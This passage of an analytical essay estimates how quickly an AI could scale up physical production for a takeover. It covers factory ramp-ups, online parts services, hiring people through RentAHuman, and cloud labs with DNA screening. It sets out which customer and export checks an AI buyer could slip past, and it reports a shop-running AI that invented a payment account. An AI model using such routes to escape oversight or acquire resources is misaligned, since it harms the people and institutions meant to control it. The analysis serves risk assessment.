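The US Army's shell programme is a more recent test, and it has fallen far short of its target. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Army set out to raise production of 155 mm shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026), which takes its figures from the Pentagon's inspector general. Production had grown by roughly 25% a year. The Army had spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production by September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026).

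Much of the shortfall comes from the General Dynamics plant in Mesquite, Texas, which cost the Army $469 million. The Army expected it to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. The inspector general's explanation, quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), is that General Dynamics bought equipment designed for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the M795. Army officials accepted the risk because the older equipment was already available, and they expected adapting it to be faster than getting new equipment.

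The two shells have the same calibre, and the M795 is only slightly longer and heavier. They are far more alike than a car and a robot. The Army had announced that the plant would switch between shells of different sizes with "minimal changeover requirements". General Dynamics now plans to spend $200 million of its own money and replace the equipment, according to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites.

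Like Mesquite, two of the three existing plants that make shell bodies missed their targets. The plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, was making 15,000 a month instead of 35,000 because of problems upgrading its equipment. A Canadian plant was making about 10,000 instead of 15,000. Only the plant in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, met its goal of 21,000. When the Army first postponed its target for total output, a spokesperson blamed "Supply chains, raw materials, et cetera", according to Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

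Other plants fill the finished bodies with explosive. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the Army hopes these plants can fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. That capacity will be of little use if there aren't enough bodies to fill. An AI expanding a supply chain would face the same problem, since the slowest supplier would limit output.

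A new US tank round has had even worse delays. Peck (2026) reports in *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* that the contractor delivered 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026.

The German arms company Rheinmetall built a shell plant much faster. It broke ground at Unterlüß, in Lower Saxony, on 12 February 2024 and began test production about 15 months later, according to Janes. At the opening, Rheinmetall (2025) planned to make up to 25,000 shells in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and as many as 350,000 in 2027. Even on the company's own schedule, increasing production takes longer than building the plant did. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Новий завод Rheinmetall вже передав Україні десятки тисяч 155-мм снарядів* (2026) that the plant made tens of thousands of shells for Ukraine in less than a year.

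Rheinmetall also planned a shell factory in Ukraine. More than two and a half years later, the factory hasn't produced a shell and may never open, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall's planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026). Rheinmetall knew how to design a shell and equip a factory in both countries, so a lack of engineering knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. An AI that knew everything Rheinmetall knows could have got either result.

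### Drones that began in workshops

Ukrainian manufacturers make small "first-person view" drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Denain and Rivière describe how production began in artisan workshops, without traditional factories, and rose to more than 2 million drones a year.

The drones are small, and makers could buy most of the motors, batteries and electronics from firms that already supplied hobbyists, so the work was mainly assembly. Very few of the parts were new, which fits Musk's rule that production is hardest to ramp up when the parts are new.

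Of all these cases, the drones best support Karnofsky's argument that AIs could win with numbers and money. Armed drones are useful in a war, and workshops can make them without converting a car plant. But the workshops depended on a great many willing people and on parts from factories already running, and an AI using the same approach would need both. Small drones also can't run a power station or build more drones.

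### Epoch AI's comparison

Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after six sudden jumps in demand. They express growth as a yearly multiplier, so 2 means output doubled in a year. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Speed-up | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
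| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

They conclude that the shocks sped up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Rubber and drones fall outside that range. Rubber started from almost nothing, which makes a high multiplier much easier to reach. The figure for drones covers the whole world, and growth in Ukraine was presumably much faster.

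The speed-up is a slightly odd measure because shells and US tanks both score 1.7, even though shell production had been flat and tank production was already more than doubling every year. The last column matters more for an AI that wanted a large stock of machines quickly. It shows that factories under wartime pressure doubled their output of complex vehicles and aircraft in 6 to 13 months. The shell figure also combines two continents, and the figure for the US alone is much lower.

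Denain and Rivière are unsure whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robot production. If robots could replace much of manual labour, companies would have a stronger motive to expand than in any of these cases, but a government at war can redirect whole industries. They also assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, so their figures are a baseline for arguments about superintelligence.

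They think building a new factory in China would take about 6 to 9 months with unlimited money, compared with the more usual 10 to 12. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from ground-breaking to trial production in 8 months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although Hyundai's plant in Georgia and Rheinmetall's at Unterlüß both took somewhat less. Converting an existing plant therefore saves a lot of time in the US but little in China, where builders can put up a new one about as fast.

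These times make the schedule in *AI 2027* look very tight. Even if its robot zones opened on 1 January 2028 and finished every conversion in six months, they would have only six months left to ramp up to a million robots a month. Willow Run's ramp-up took 19 months. The scenario's defenders would have to show that superintelligent management could cut most of that time.

### What instant design would save

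As in Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip example, speeding up one stage of a factory conversion can save no more than the time that stage takes. Suppose a conversion takes nine months, with two spent on design and seven on the physical steps (making tools, delivering parts, installing equipment, running trials and ramping up). An AI that finished the design instantly would still need seven months, a saving of 22%. It would save less if people would otherwise have ordered parts and cleared the floor during the design stage. To finish in two months, it would also have to complete the physical steps three and a half times as fast.

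Better planning would shorten some of the physical steps, because people waste a good deal of time redoing work and waiting. A more capable planner might have realised in 2022 that the M107 equipment wouldn't be good enough, and ordered new equipment at once. In its best month Willow Run worked 468 of 720 hours, so running day and night might have raised output by up to half, if Ford had found the workers and the machines had kept going. An AI could find suppliers in hours, coach new workers through earpieces as Davidson and Hadshar imagine, and trace faults on the line as they appeared.

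Other steps depend on machines and materials. Toolmakers have to forge, cut and harden the new dies, and their machines run at a limited speed. A rich customer could pay to go to the front of a toolmaker's queue, but an AI trying to convert hundreds of plants at once would be waiting mostly behind its own orders. Heavy presses also have to travel by ship and truck, and their concrete foundations need time to set.

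Trials take time too. Suppose a new line makes one product a minute, as Hyundai's in Georgia does, and has a hidden fault that ruins one in every 10,000. The line would have to run around the clock for about three weeks, making about 30,000 products, for there to be a 95% chance of the fault appearing at least once. With good sensors and a good theory of the process, an AI might spot the cause before anything failed. But it couldn't count on that for every fault, and parts that wear out after months of use would be even harder to check.

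A commenter on the LessWrong post *How quickly could robots scale up* argued that human records are the wrong limit for a superintelligence. If it was involved at every level of the process, the commenter argued, its slowest pace would be perhaps five times that of wartime expansion. At that pace, the nine-month conversion would take less than eight weeks. Even if design took no time, the physical steps would have to go almost four times as fast.

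That seems possible for a product like a ventilator. People without superhuman help delivered the first ones in a month, using an existing design and simple assembly. It is much less plausible for shell forging or car bodies, where the AI would have to speed up the toolmakers and their suppliers as well as the plant. The commenter's condition that superintelligence be involved at every level therefore matters a great deal, because an AI that controlled only one factory would still have to wait for the firms that supply it.

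### The cooperation behind these figures

In all these cases, owners, governments and most workers wanted the project to succeed. GM had the support of its union, the regulator and the White House. Its contract came under the Defense Production Act, a US law that obliged GM to put the ventilators ahead of other orders and could be used to make suppliers sell it parts (Michigan Public, *GM Will Build 30,000 Ventilators For U.S. Government*, 2020). Some line workers said they joined because they felt a duty to help. The British government covered its manufacturers' reasonable costs and protected them from some kinds of lawsuit. Rheinmetall thanked local authorities for their extensive support.

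An AI working against a plant's owner would have none of this help. A toolmaker could refuse the job, a supplier could ask who had approved the order, and workers could go home. An AI that people were resisting would therefore need longer than the fastest times in the record. Those times are more relevant to an AI that people trusted, such as the one in *AI 2027*, which gets the sort of help GM had, but on a much larger scale.

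Full cooperation doesn't guarantee speed. Mesquite was slow even though it had an experienced contractor and a government customer that badly wanted the shells. An AI acting as an ordinary customer would get only partial cooperation. The firm it paid would have good reason to do the work, but the AI couldn't use the Defense Production Act to make that firm's suppliers put its orders first.

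## What an AI could get by placing orders and hiring people

A customer with a design and a credit card can have metal or plastic parts made within days, usually without speaking to anyone at the factory. An AI could do the same without breaking into anything, and the companies involved would want its business. But ordering parts is far from building a robot army, and the AI would have to deal with more people as its orders became larger and more complicated.

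### From a design file to a box of parts

Protolabs, an American manufacturer of custom parts, does nearly all its business over the internet. According to Protolabs' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, an order goes roughly like this:

1. The customer uploads a 3D computer model of the part.
2. Software checks whether the machines can make that shape, and works out a price.
3. The customer receives a link to the quotation by email, adjusts the options while watching the price change, and places the order.
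4. Protolabs makes the part itself, or its software passes the job to an outside manufacturer within minutes.
5. The manufacturer inspects the part and ships it.

Protolabs offers machining, 3D printing, sheet metal work and injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould. The quickest parts take one day. Customers pay by card, and established business customers can pay by invoice instead. They can order a single part or more than a million, but the company has deliberately avoided routine high-volume work. Many customers want a prototype, or a first batch to use while another firm prepares the tools for mass production.

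Xometry runs an online marketplace for the same kind of work. In 2025 it had 81,821 buyers and 4,996 suppliers, according to its annual report. Xometry's software gives the buyer an instant price and delivery time, and a supplier then accepts the job. Large customers can connect their own purchasing software to the marketplace. An AI agent could easily buy through this system, since software already does much of the buying.

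An engineer used to study each drawing before quoting a price, and might have phoned the customer with questions. Protolabs says its technology has removed most of the skilled labour from quoting and making parts. People still see the order later. Someone at a Xometry supplier normally decides whether to take the job, and machinists and inspectors handle the finished parts. But they mainly check that the part matches the drawing, and they couldn't tell a bracket for a hostile AI's robot from any other bracket.

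### Why a machine is harder to order than its parts

A robot also needs motors, bearings, batteries and chips, which come from specialist firms, and somebody has to assemble and test it. GM lined up suppliers for its ventilator within days, but it had a large purchasing department and dealt with firms that already knew it.

An AI could pay a contract manufacturer to handle the assembly. The manufacturer would typically study the design and parts list, suggest changes, build prototypes, prepare tools and fixtures, and run a trial batch before starting full production. The price and delivery time depend on the product, so there is no instant quote or standard schedule. Engineers on both sides talk throughout, so quite a few people would understand what they were making. Because the manufacturer has to buy components and set aside floor space long before it ships anything, it would want to know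 that the customer could pay, and an unknown customer might have to pay a large deposit first.

The online services are also small by industrial standards. Protolabs (2026) reported revenue of $533.1 million for 2025, and Xometry's marketplace took in $630 million. Their combined revenue was less than a sixth of the cost of Hyundai's site in Georgia. If an AI ordered 100,000 robots at $100,000 each, the price Davidson and Hadshar assumed, the order would cost $10 billion, more than eight times that combined revenue.

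The wider industry could absorb an order of that size more easily. Xometry estimates that the market for the processes it offers is worth about $275 billion a year, so the machine tools exist. But they are spread across thousands of mostly small firms, and the AI would need somebody to make sure that parts from different firms fitted together. The AI would also stop being anonymous quite early, because only a little over 140 of Xometry's accounts spent $500,000 or more in 2025, and the company has a sales team for large customers.

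### What the checks on orders cover

Several checks apply to a commercial order. Banks have to identify the people and companies that open accounts. Export controls restrict the sale of certain goods and technical information, depending on where they are going, who will use them and what for. Sanctions forbid business with listed people and companies, and most business with a few countries.

These rules target particular people, countries and goods, so they mostly don't cover a harmless-looking part sold to a domestic customer. Even for exports, the US Commerce Department says that only a relatively small percentage need a licence from it. The department expects exporters to watch for warning signs, such as a customer who is reluctant to explain what a product is for, and to clear them up before shipping, but this depends on somebody at the firm noticing them.

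Xometry tells its investors that export controls and sanctions apply to its business, and that it can't guarantee all its employees, contractors and partners will comply with the law. American companies routinely include such warnings in their annual reports, so this one isn't evidence of any particular failure.

Identity checks would help least in the situation Christiano expects, where companies have already put AI in charge of their operations. A bank checking the customer's identity would correctly find a real company with a long trading history, but it would learn nothing about the goals of the AI running that company.

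### AI agents as buyers and shopkeepers

According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), an AI agent can already buy things, fill in forms, and message and pay workers on hiring sites, but only if a user supplies card details or a login. Early users told Fortune (2026) in February that agents left running around the clock were fragile, needed a lot of supervision, and worked best on simple, low-stakes jobs.

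In the best-known test of an AI in business, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs stocked the fridge. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told people to pay into an account it had made up. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it didn't accept.

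Newer models with better tools ran the shop in a second round later that year, and it mostly stopped losing money. People could still talk the AI into bad ideas. It was ready to agree a price for a future delivery of onions until somebody pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, including a PlayStation.

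These are poor evidence of what an AI could do now, because the models were much weaker than today's and most of their mistakes were errors of judgement. A more capable model should make fewer such errors, and a hostile one would presumably be harder to talk into giving things away, though it would still need a person to stock the fridge.

### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people to do that sort of job. An agent can search for workers, post an ad and release the payment through software. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that the founders built the site in a day and a half, and that about 145,000 people joined on one day in its first week. Semafor describes an agent that helped run a convention, detected that the beer was running low, and paid a person to bring more.

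To find out how much work the site was really providing, Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 ads publicly visible on 20 February (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026). Posters had put these ads up over about two weeks. The site gives each poster an identifier that depends on how they connected, so the researchers could tell that 204 ads came through the ordinary website and 99 through channels meant for software.

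AI agents did not necessarily decide to post the third of the ads that came through the software channels. One account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, but a person with a simple program could do the same. A third could also be too low a count of ads posted by AI agents, since an AI using a web browser would look like a human visitor. Workers couldn't tell from the site's labels, which described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 ads, including all 99 that came through the software channels.

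The gap between people looking for work and people getting it was enormous:

| Measure, 20 February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers | about 539,000 |
| Places for workers across all ads | 12,049 |
| Applications | 29,953 |
| Ads marked as completed | 37 |
| Completed ads with at least one place filled | 2 |

There were about 45 registered workers for every place. Many of the places came from a few ads, each recruiting hundreds of people for a trivial task such as following a social media account. In Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown by channel, the people who posted the ads had filled only 0.8% of the places. Another count in the paper implies about 2.4%.

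Posters marked 35 ads as completed even though they hadn't hired anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many posters get what they want from applicants this way and then close the ad. One trial can't show how common that is, and some posters may have closed ads they no longer needed. Agents can also book a worker directly, without an ad, so the site may have provided more paid work than these figures show.

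Very little of the advertised work resembled manufacturing. The median pay was $25 per worker, and people could do more than 90% of the jobs remotely. Mehta and Deshkumar judged that some ads sought help with fraud or other abuse, which simple screening rules would have flagged.

One ad was more relevant to takeover. An agent offered $90 for a 3D modeller to design a shell for a companion robot, with exact dimensions and holes for a camera. "I need a body," it wrote. Thirty-one people applied. The timing of the account's posts suggested that an AI had written the ad by itself, though Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't be certain. An online parts service could probably have printed the finished design in a few days, but the motors, battery and assembly would have been a separate problem.

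Later reports also point to a shortage of work. A WIRED reporter offered himself on the site for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. In his profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the site's co-founder Alexander Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, which is four cents per user a month. A separate site with a similar name, RentHuman.com, had taken $92 in total by late November, according to TrustMRR's *RentHuman.com*.

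Sign-ups have slowed too. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported that RentAHuman had more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, and in early December its home page advertised just over 787,000 profiles. The home page gave no figure for completed jobs.

Many people are willing to work for software, or at least to fill in a free form saying they are. The site lacks agents with money and useful work for people to do, and a hostile AI might have both. Even so, 787,000 people, most of whom have probably never done a job through the site, are far fewer than the tens of millions who Cotra guesses keep today's AI running.

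RentAHuman may be a poor guide to the limits of hired labour, though. Most people who do physical work have an employer, who provides a building, equipment, training and a regular wage. An AI that ran a real company could recruit staff as any other company does, and they would be much more useful in a factory than strangers hired for an afternoon. But because they would be there every day, they would also have more chances to wonder what the factory was for.

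### Who answers for an AI's instructions

No legal system treats an AI agent as a person, so an agent can't be a party to a contract. In the JURIST commentary, an Iranian lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman asks who the other party is when someone accepts an agent's job. It could be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the website. If nobody pays, the worker may not know whom to sue. The lawyer also thinks courts might treat some of these workers as employees, because an agent's instructions can be so exact that they leave no room for judgement.

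The lawyer never did a job, because the site said its ads weren't available in Iran. The commentary argues that automated compliance checks often block far more than sanctions law requires. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar had found no sign that anyone was moderating the content of ads on the same site. Apparently, the site screened people by country but did little to check what the jobs were for.

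Criminal law is also hard to apply, because most serious crimes require intent or some other guilty state of mind, and Krook points out that the law doesn't recognise an AI as having a mind. A worker who doesn't know that a job is part of a crime may be innocent, and the user may have asked for something legal, so possibly nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines whose makers can't predict what they will do.

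Krook would close the gap by holding users and workers liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they meant no harm, and developers liable for harm to the public. He finds punishing the AI itself impractical.

This proposal would help prevent a takeover mainly through its effect on workers. The threat of a fine or prison would do little to deter an AI that expects to end up in charge, but it would give a machinist or a driver a reason to ask what a job was for. Many of them would have no way to find out, though, and would be punished for somebody else's plan. Putting more of the duty on contract manufacturers would probably be fairer, because they see the whole product and have lawyers.

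Company law might hinder an AI less than criminal law would. In a 1986 book described in JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that gradually replaced its workers with machines, let computers make its decisions, and bought back its own shares until it had no owners. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this, and that outsiders would hardly notice. If he was right, the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario might be able to hold property through a company with no people in it. They could more easily use a company whose human directors followed the AIs' advice.

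### What money buys at each level

An AI can get most of the benefit of operating a plant as built by buying the plant's normal products, without having to run it. This works very well for small quantities. Anyone with a modest budget can buy a few hundred custom parts and some ordinary motors and hire a person to assemble them, or buy robots and drones that are already on sale. For large quantities, the AI would have to outbid other customers or wait, and a manufacturer selling its entire output to one unknown buyer would surely want to know more about that buyer.

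A customer can also pay to have a plant converted, but money doesn't make the conversion quick. The US Army spent billions of dollars on its shell programme and still fell far behind its target. An AI might manage its contractors better than the Army did, but it would still depend on their toolmakers and have to explain the product to the engineers who would make it.

Paying a manufacturer to expand requires more trust than ordering from its existing factories. A firm that builds a factory for one customer relies on that customer to keep ordering for years, so it will want a large deposit or a long contract from someone it can sue. An established company could offer that even if an AI was making its decisions, but an AI agent with only a stolen payment card could not.

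An AI that buys what it needs isn't self-sufficient, because every purchase depends on somebody who wants the money. It could buy robots and machine tools that might one day work without people, but until then it would need banks to process its payments, courts to enforce its contracts and suppliers who expected to spend what they earned. It would therefore have to avoid doing anything that made people stop accepting money.

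## What cloud labs allow and where they stop

Cloud labs sell experiments to remote customers, much as online machine shops sell parts. An AI that needed to test something in biology or chemistry could hire one instead of equipping its own laboratory. An AI model has already directed tens of thousands of small experiments through one. But there are very few cloud labs, people still do much of the work in them, and they mostly produce data.

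### How an experiment runs

An experiment at a cloud lab usually goes like this:

1. The customer describes the experiment in the lab's software.
2. Engineers at the lab help to adapt it to the instruments.
3. Staff prepare the materials and load them into the machines.
4. Instruments mix, heat and measure the samples, and robots carry the samples between them.
5. The software returns the data, with a record of the commands that produced them.

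Adapting an experiment to a cloud lab can take a lot of work. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that each lab has its own software for specifying experiments. Customers have to translate their experiment into it, check that the lab has suitable instruments, and work with the lab's engineers to fix problems. This is mainly worth the effort for someone who wants to repeat the same procedure many times.

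In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a cloud lab in Boston that belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robotic arm. A track carries plastic trays of samples between carts, and engineers can combine the carts in different ways. Koren and colleagues wanted this kind of modular design for factories. It is easier to build in a laboratory because the samples all travel in trays of a standard size and the joints between machines don't have to withstand the forces of cutting metal.

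Another provider, Emerald Cloud Lab, advertises more than 150 instruments that customers can control remotely. In *Traditional Labs Present Barriers to Experimentation*, the company also promises a team of on-site scientists to deal with any instrument problems. These scientists are important because, as *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) points out, automated systems can fail when something clogs or gets contaminated, problems that experienced technicians handle routinely. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that run experiments around the clock but still need people to fix them.

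According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), cloud labs work best for experiments that a customer can build from an established set of operations. The review also predicts that they will make possible "virtual" drug companies with scientific expertise but no complete laboratory of their own. An AI with money would be in much the same position as these companies.

### How many there are

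A 2025 RAND study counted 15 cloud lab organisations in five countries. According to the forum post, most of these seem to be private companies' internal systems, which outsiders can't use. Its author, writing just after Ginkgo launched its service, knew of only three main commercial providers: Ginkgo, Emerald and Strateos. Strateos was already moving towards installing its software at clients' sites.

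The author was responding to a podcast guest who had claimed there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud labs. RAND counted organisations, while the author counted services that a scientist or start-up could hire, so their counts don't really conflict. The author's count is more relevant to an AI that wanted to be a customer, while RAND's would be more relevant if the AI already worked inside one of the companies.

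Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and Emerald and Ginkgo had few customers. The post quotes Tessa Alexanian, who wrote a primer on cloud labs for policymakers, as saying that getting started is more like "establish a client relationship" than "open an account and make an order". Cloud lab staff therefore know their customers far better than the staff of an online parts service do, and they will ask what an experiment is for.

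More labs are likely to be built. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026) summarises a bipartisan US bill that would tell the National Science Foundation to set up a national network of cloud labs, partly to produce data for training AI models. Companies are also buying their own equipment. In September 2026 the pharmaceutical company Novo, which had previously hired Ginkgo for outside research, chose it to build an automated lab at a new site in Massachusetts, as Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*. Ginkgo's system can connect to AI agents that write experimental protocols. This fits Christiano's expectation that owners will put AI in charge for their own reasons, although Novo's scientists would still set the wider goals.

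### Experiments that AI has directed

Machines were choosing their own experiments long before language models existed. Fox and Martens describe Adam, a "robot scientist" whose makers reported its discoveries in 2009. Adam formed and tested hypotheses about yeast metabolism, and people later confirmed its conclusions by hand. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist on OpenAI's GPT-4. It searched scientific papers and equipment manuals, wrote code and controlled instruments, and it could plan and carry out chemical reactions.

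The best public evidence since then comes from a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo, announced in February in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, without growing living cells. (Some writers propose proteins as a first step to nanotechnology, but this project only tried to make them more cheaply.) The mixture has many interacting ingredients, so finding a better recipe takes a lot of trial and error. The team made a harmless protein that glows green, so the output was easy to measure.

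In six months the lab tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, which are trays with hundreds of tiny wells. The six main rounds of the experiment account for 29,527 of those mixtures. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for the best published one, a saving of 40%. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. The work was divided as follows:

| Task | Who or what did it |
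|---|---|
| Choosing the mixtures | GPT-5 |
| Checking that the lab could run each design | Validation software |
| Writing the robots' basic procedures | Ginkgo staff |
| Preparing and loading ingredients | Ginkgo staff |
| Mixing, incubating and measuring | Instruments and robots |
| Interpreting results and planning the next round | GPT-5 |
| Improving the DNA and cell extract in the mixture | Ginkgo staff |
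| Testing the best recipes in tubes | People, by hand |

GPT-5 also kept a laboratory notebook of surprising results and new hypotheses. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, that first seeing one of its entries was a "really wild moment". In the first round, GPT-5 recorded in the notebook that identical mixtures were giving very different results, and the staff changed some of the ingredients so that the machines could measure them out more accurately.

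It is hard to tell how much of the 40% saving was due to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing the previous best recipe. At around the same time, the staff improved the DNA and the cell extract. The team compared its recipe with the published one, but didn't report how well human scientists or simpler software would have done with the same lab.

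Of the 480 plates in the main rounds, only two had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong, so every well contained two kinds of sugar and nothing that could make a protein. This is an impressive record, but the model had help from validation software, which rejected some designs before they reached the lab. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed to allow for these rejections.

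The team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins and could detect only nine of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other proteins and that the work still needed experienced operators.

GPT-5 is much weaker than the models available at the end of 2026, so its mistakes are poor evidence of how well AI can plan experiments now. A better model might also have warned the staff which ingredients would cause trouble, but it still couldn't have loaded the machines itself.

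The project gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI could save time by running many experiments in parallel. A human team would be unlikely to try 36,000 mixtures by hand. With more machines and better preparation, an AI might also have finished all six rounds in weeks. The last three took two months, nearly three weeks each, although a reaction usually ran for only 20 hours. An AI couldn't have cut a round to 20 hours, because each round filled dozens of plates that had to share instruments, and people had to prepare the materials.

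### Why a lab is not a factory

The lab tested each of the 36,000 mixtures four times, in drops of 20 microlitres, so the whole project used about three litres of liquid. Even if every drop had produced as much protein as the best recipes did in tubes, the total would have been only about nine grams.

Making more protein takes more than using more liquid. The cheapest recipe made about 3 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 grams per litre in the small wells of the plates, even though the volume was 20 microlitres in both. The team thinks the difference came largely from how much oxygen reached the mixture. If changing the container can alter the yield tenfold, a recipe that works in a drop may need much more work before it runs in a factory's tank. The factory would then face the ramp-up problem of producing the same quality in every batch for months.

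A cloud lab is also limited to the instruments and ingredients it has. GPT-5 suggested so many additional ingredients that the team asked it to rank them. People bought the ones that were available, but they couldn't find suppliers for most of the suggested enzymes. In terms of the five levels of physical capability, the model was helping to operate the lab as built, and it could suggest changes but relied on people to make them.

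Expanding a lab is also expensive. Fox and Martens report that a single high-end instrument routinely costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and that large automated facilities have cost tens of millions. That is much less than a car plant costs, but it pays for equipment that runs experiments, and laboratory robots can't stamp car bodies, however many there are.

A cloud lab could still help an AI build industry. It might shorten the design stage of a factory conversion by finding, for example, a better battery material or a cheaper way to make a chemical. Somebody would then have to order the equipment, install it and get it working, which took most of the time in cases such as the US Army's shell plants.

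In biology, however, a small quantity may matter more than volume, because living things can multiply by themselves.

### Research on misuse

That possibility is the main reason researchers worry about cloud labs. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026) summarises RAND's work on these labs. For its 2025 study, RAND collected public information on the size, scientific field and instruments of the 15 organisations, and considered how people seeking chemical or biological weapons might exploit such labs. In an earlier commentary, RAND proposed that cloud labs form a security consortium, modelled on DNA suppliers' existing one. Its members would share screening, agree on how to verify customers, and exchange data.

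The proposal would bring some consistency to checks that mostly depend on each lab's own policy. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for the field, describes screening between an experiment's digital design and its physical execution as largely voluntary. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025) found that awareness of the risks varies significantly among cloud labs and similar companies. It recommends that they combine export-control checks with measures for biological safety and research security.

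Smith, Hanke and colleagues interviewed 21 people in late 2025, including lab operators and biosecurity specialists. Most of the operators and specialists didn't believe current automated labs could produce a dangerous organism without extensive work by people on site. The labs mainly do standard, repeatable jobs for drug and biotechnology companies, and setting up a new procedure takes considerable effort and tacit knowledge. Staff would also probably notice an unfamiliar type of experiment. But nobody has formally tested what the labs could do, and staff may be less able to keep watch as labs grow and automate more of the work.

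Smith, Hanke and colleagues want each lab's security to depend on what the lab could make if an attacker fully controlled it. A lab that could do little harm would need only ordinary precautions. The most capable labs would check their customers thoroughly, vet their staff, protect their equipment from intruders and invite outside experts to test their defences. These measures would apply whether a person or an AI was behind an attack.

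They also think that a few closely monitored labs could be easier to oversee than many small ones where people do everything by hand. The review *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* points out, however, that people who understand an experiment are less likely to see a problem in time to stop it when they are far away. The review also briefly considers a cloud lab whose own central AI turns malicious. Checking customers wouldn't help much in that case, because the danger would come from the lab's side. The best protection would probably be staff who understood the work and could stop the machines without the AI's permission.

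### Rules on screening at the end of 2026

Biological experiments often start with synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist suppliers. To screen an order, the supplier checks it for hazardous sequences, verifies the customer's identity, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how screening in the United States developed through a series of reactions by the government and private companies. Screening was voluntary until the government issued a national policy on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing the journal Science, reports that researchers with federal funding must now buy from approved suppliers when they need synthetic DNA or machines for making it. Those suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen their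 orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from about October 2027. The standards agency NIST is responsible for implementing the policy.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, wants Congress to extend the rules beyond federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the legal text for this already exists.

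The European Union and Britain also treat screening as important to their biosecurity policy, but have relied more on voluntary action. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes screening across the European Economic Area as largely voluntary and unevenly implemented, and compares ways to expand it. The British government published voluntary guidance in 2024 and has worked with RAND Europe on a survey of synthetic DNA users about the country's screening policy.

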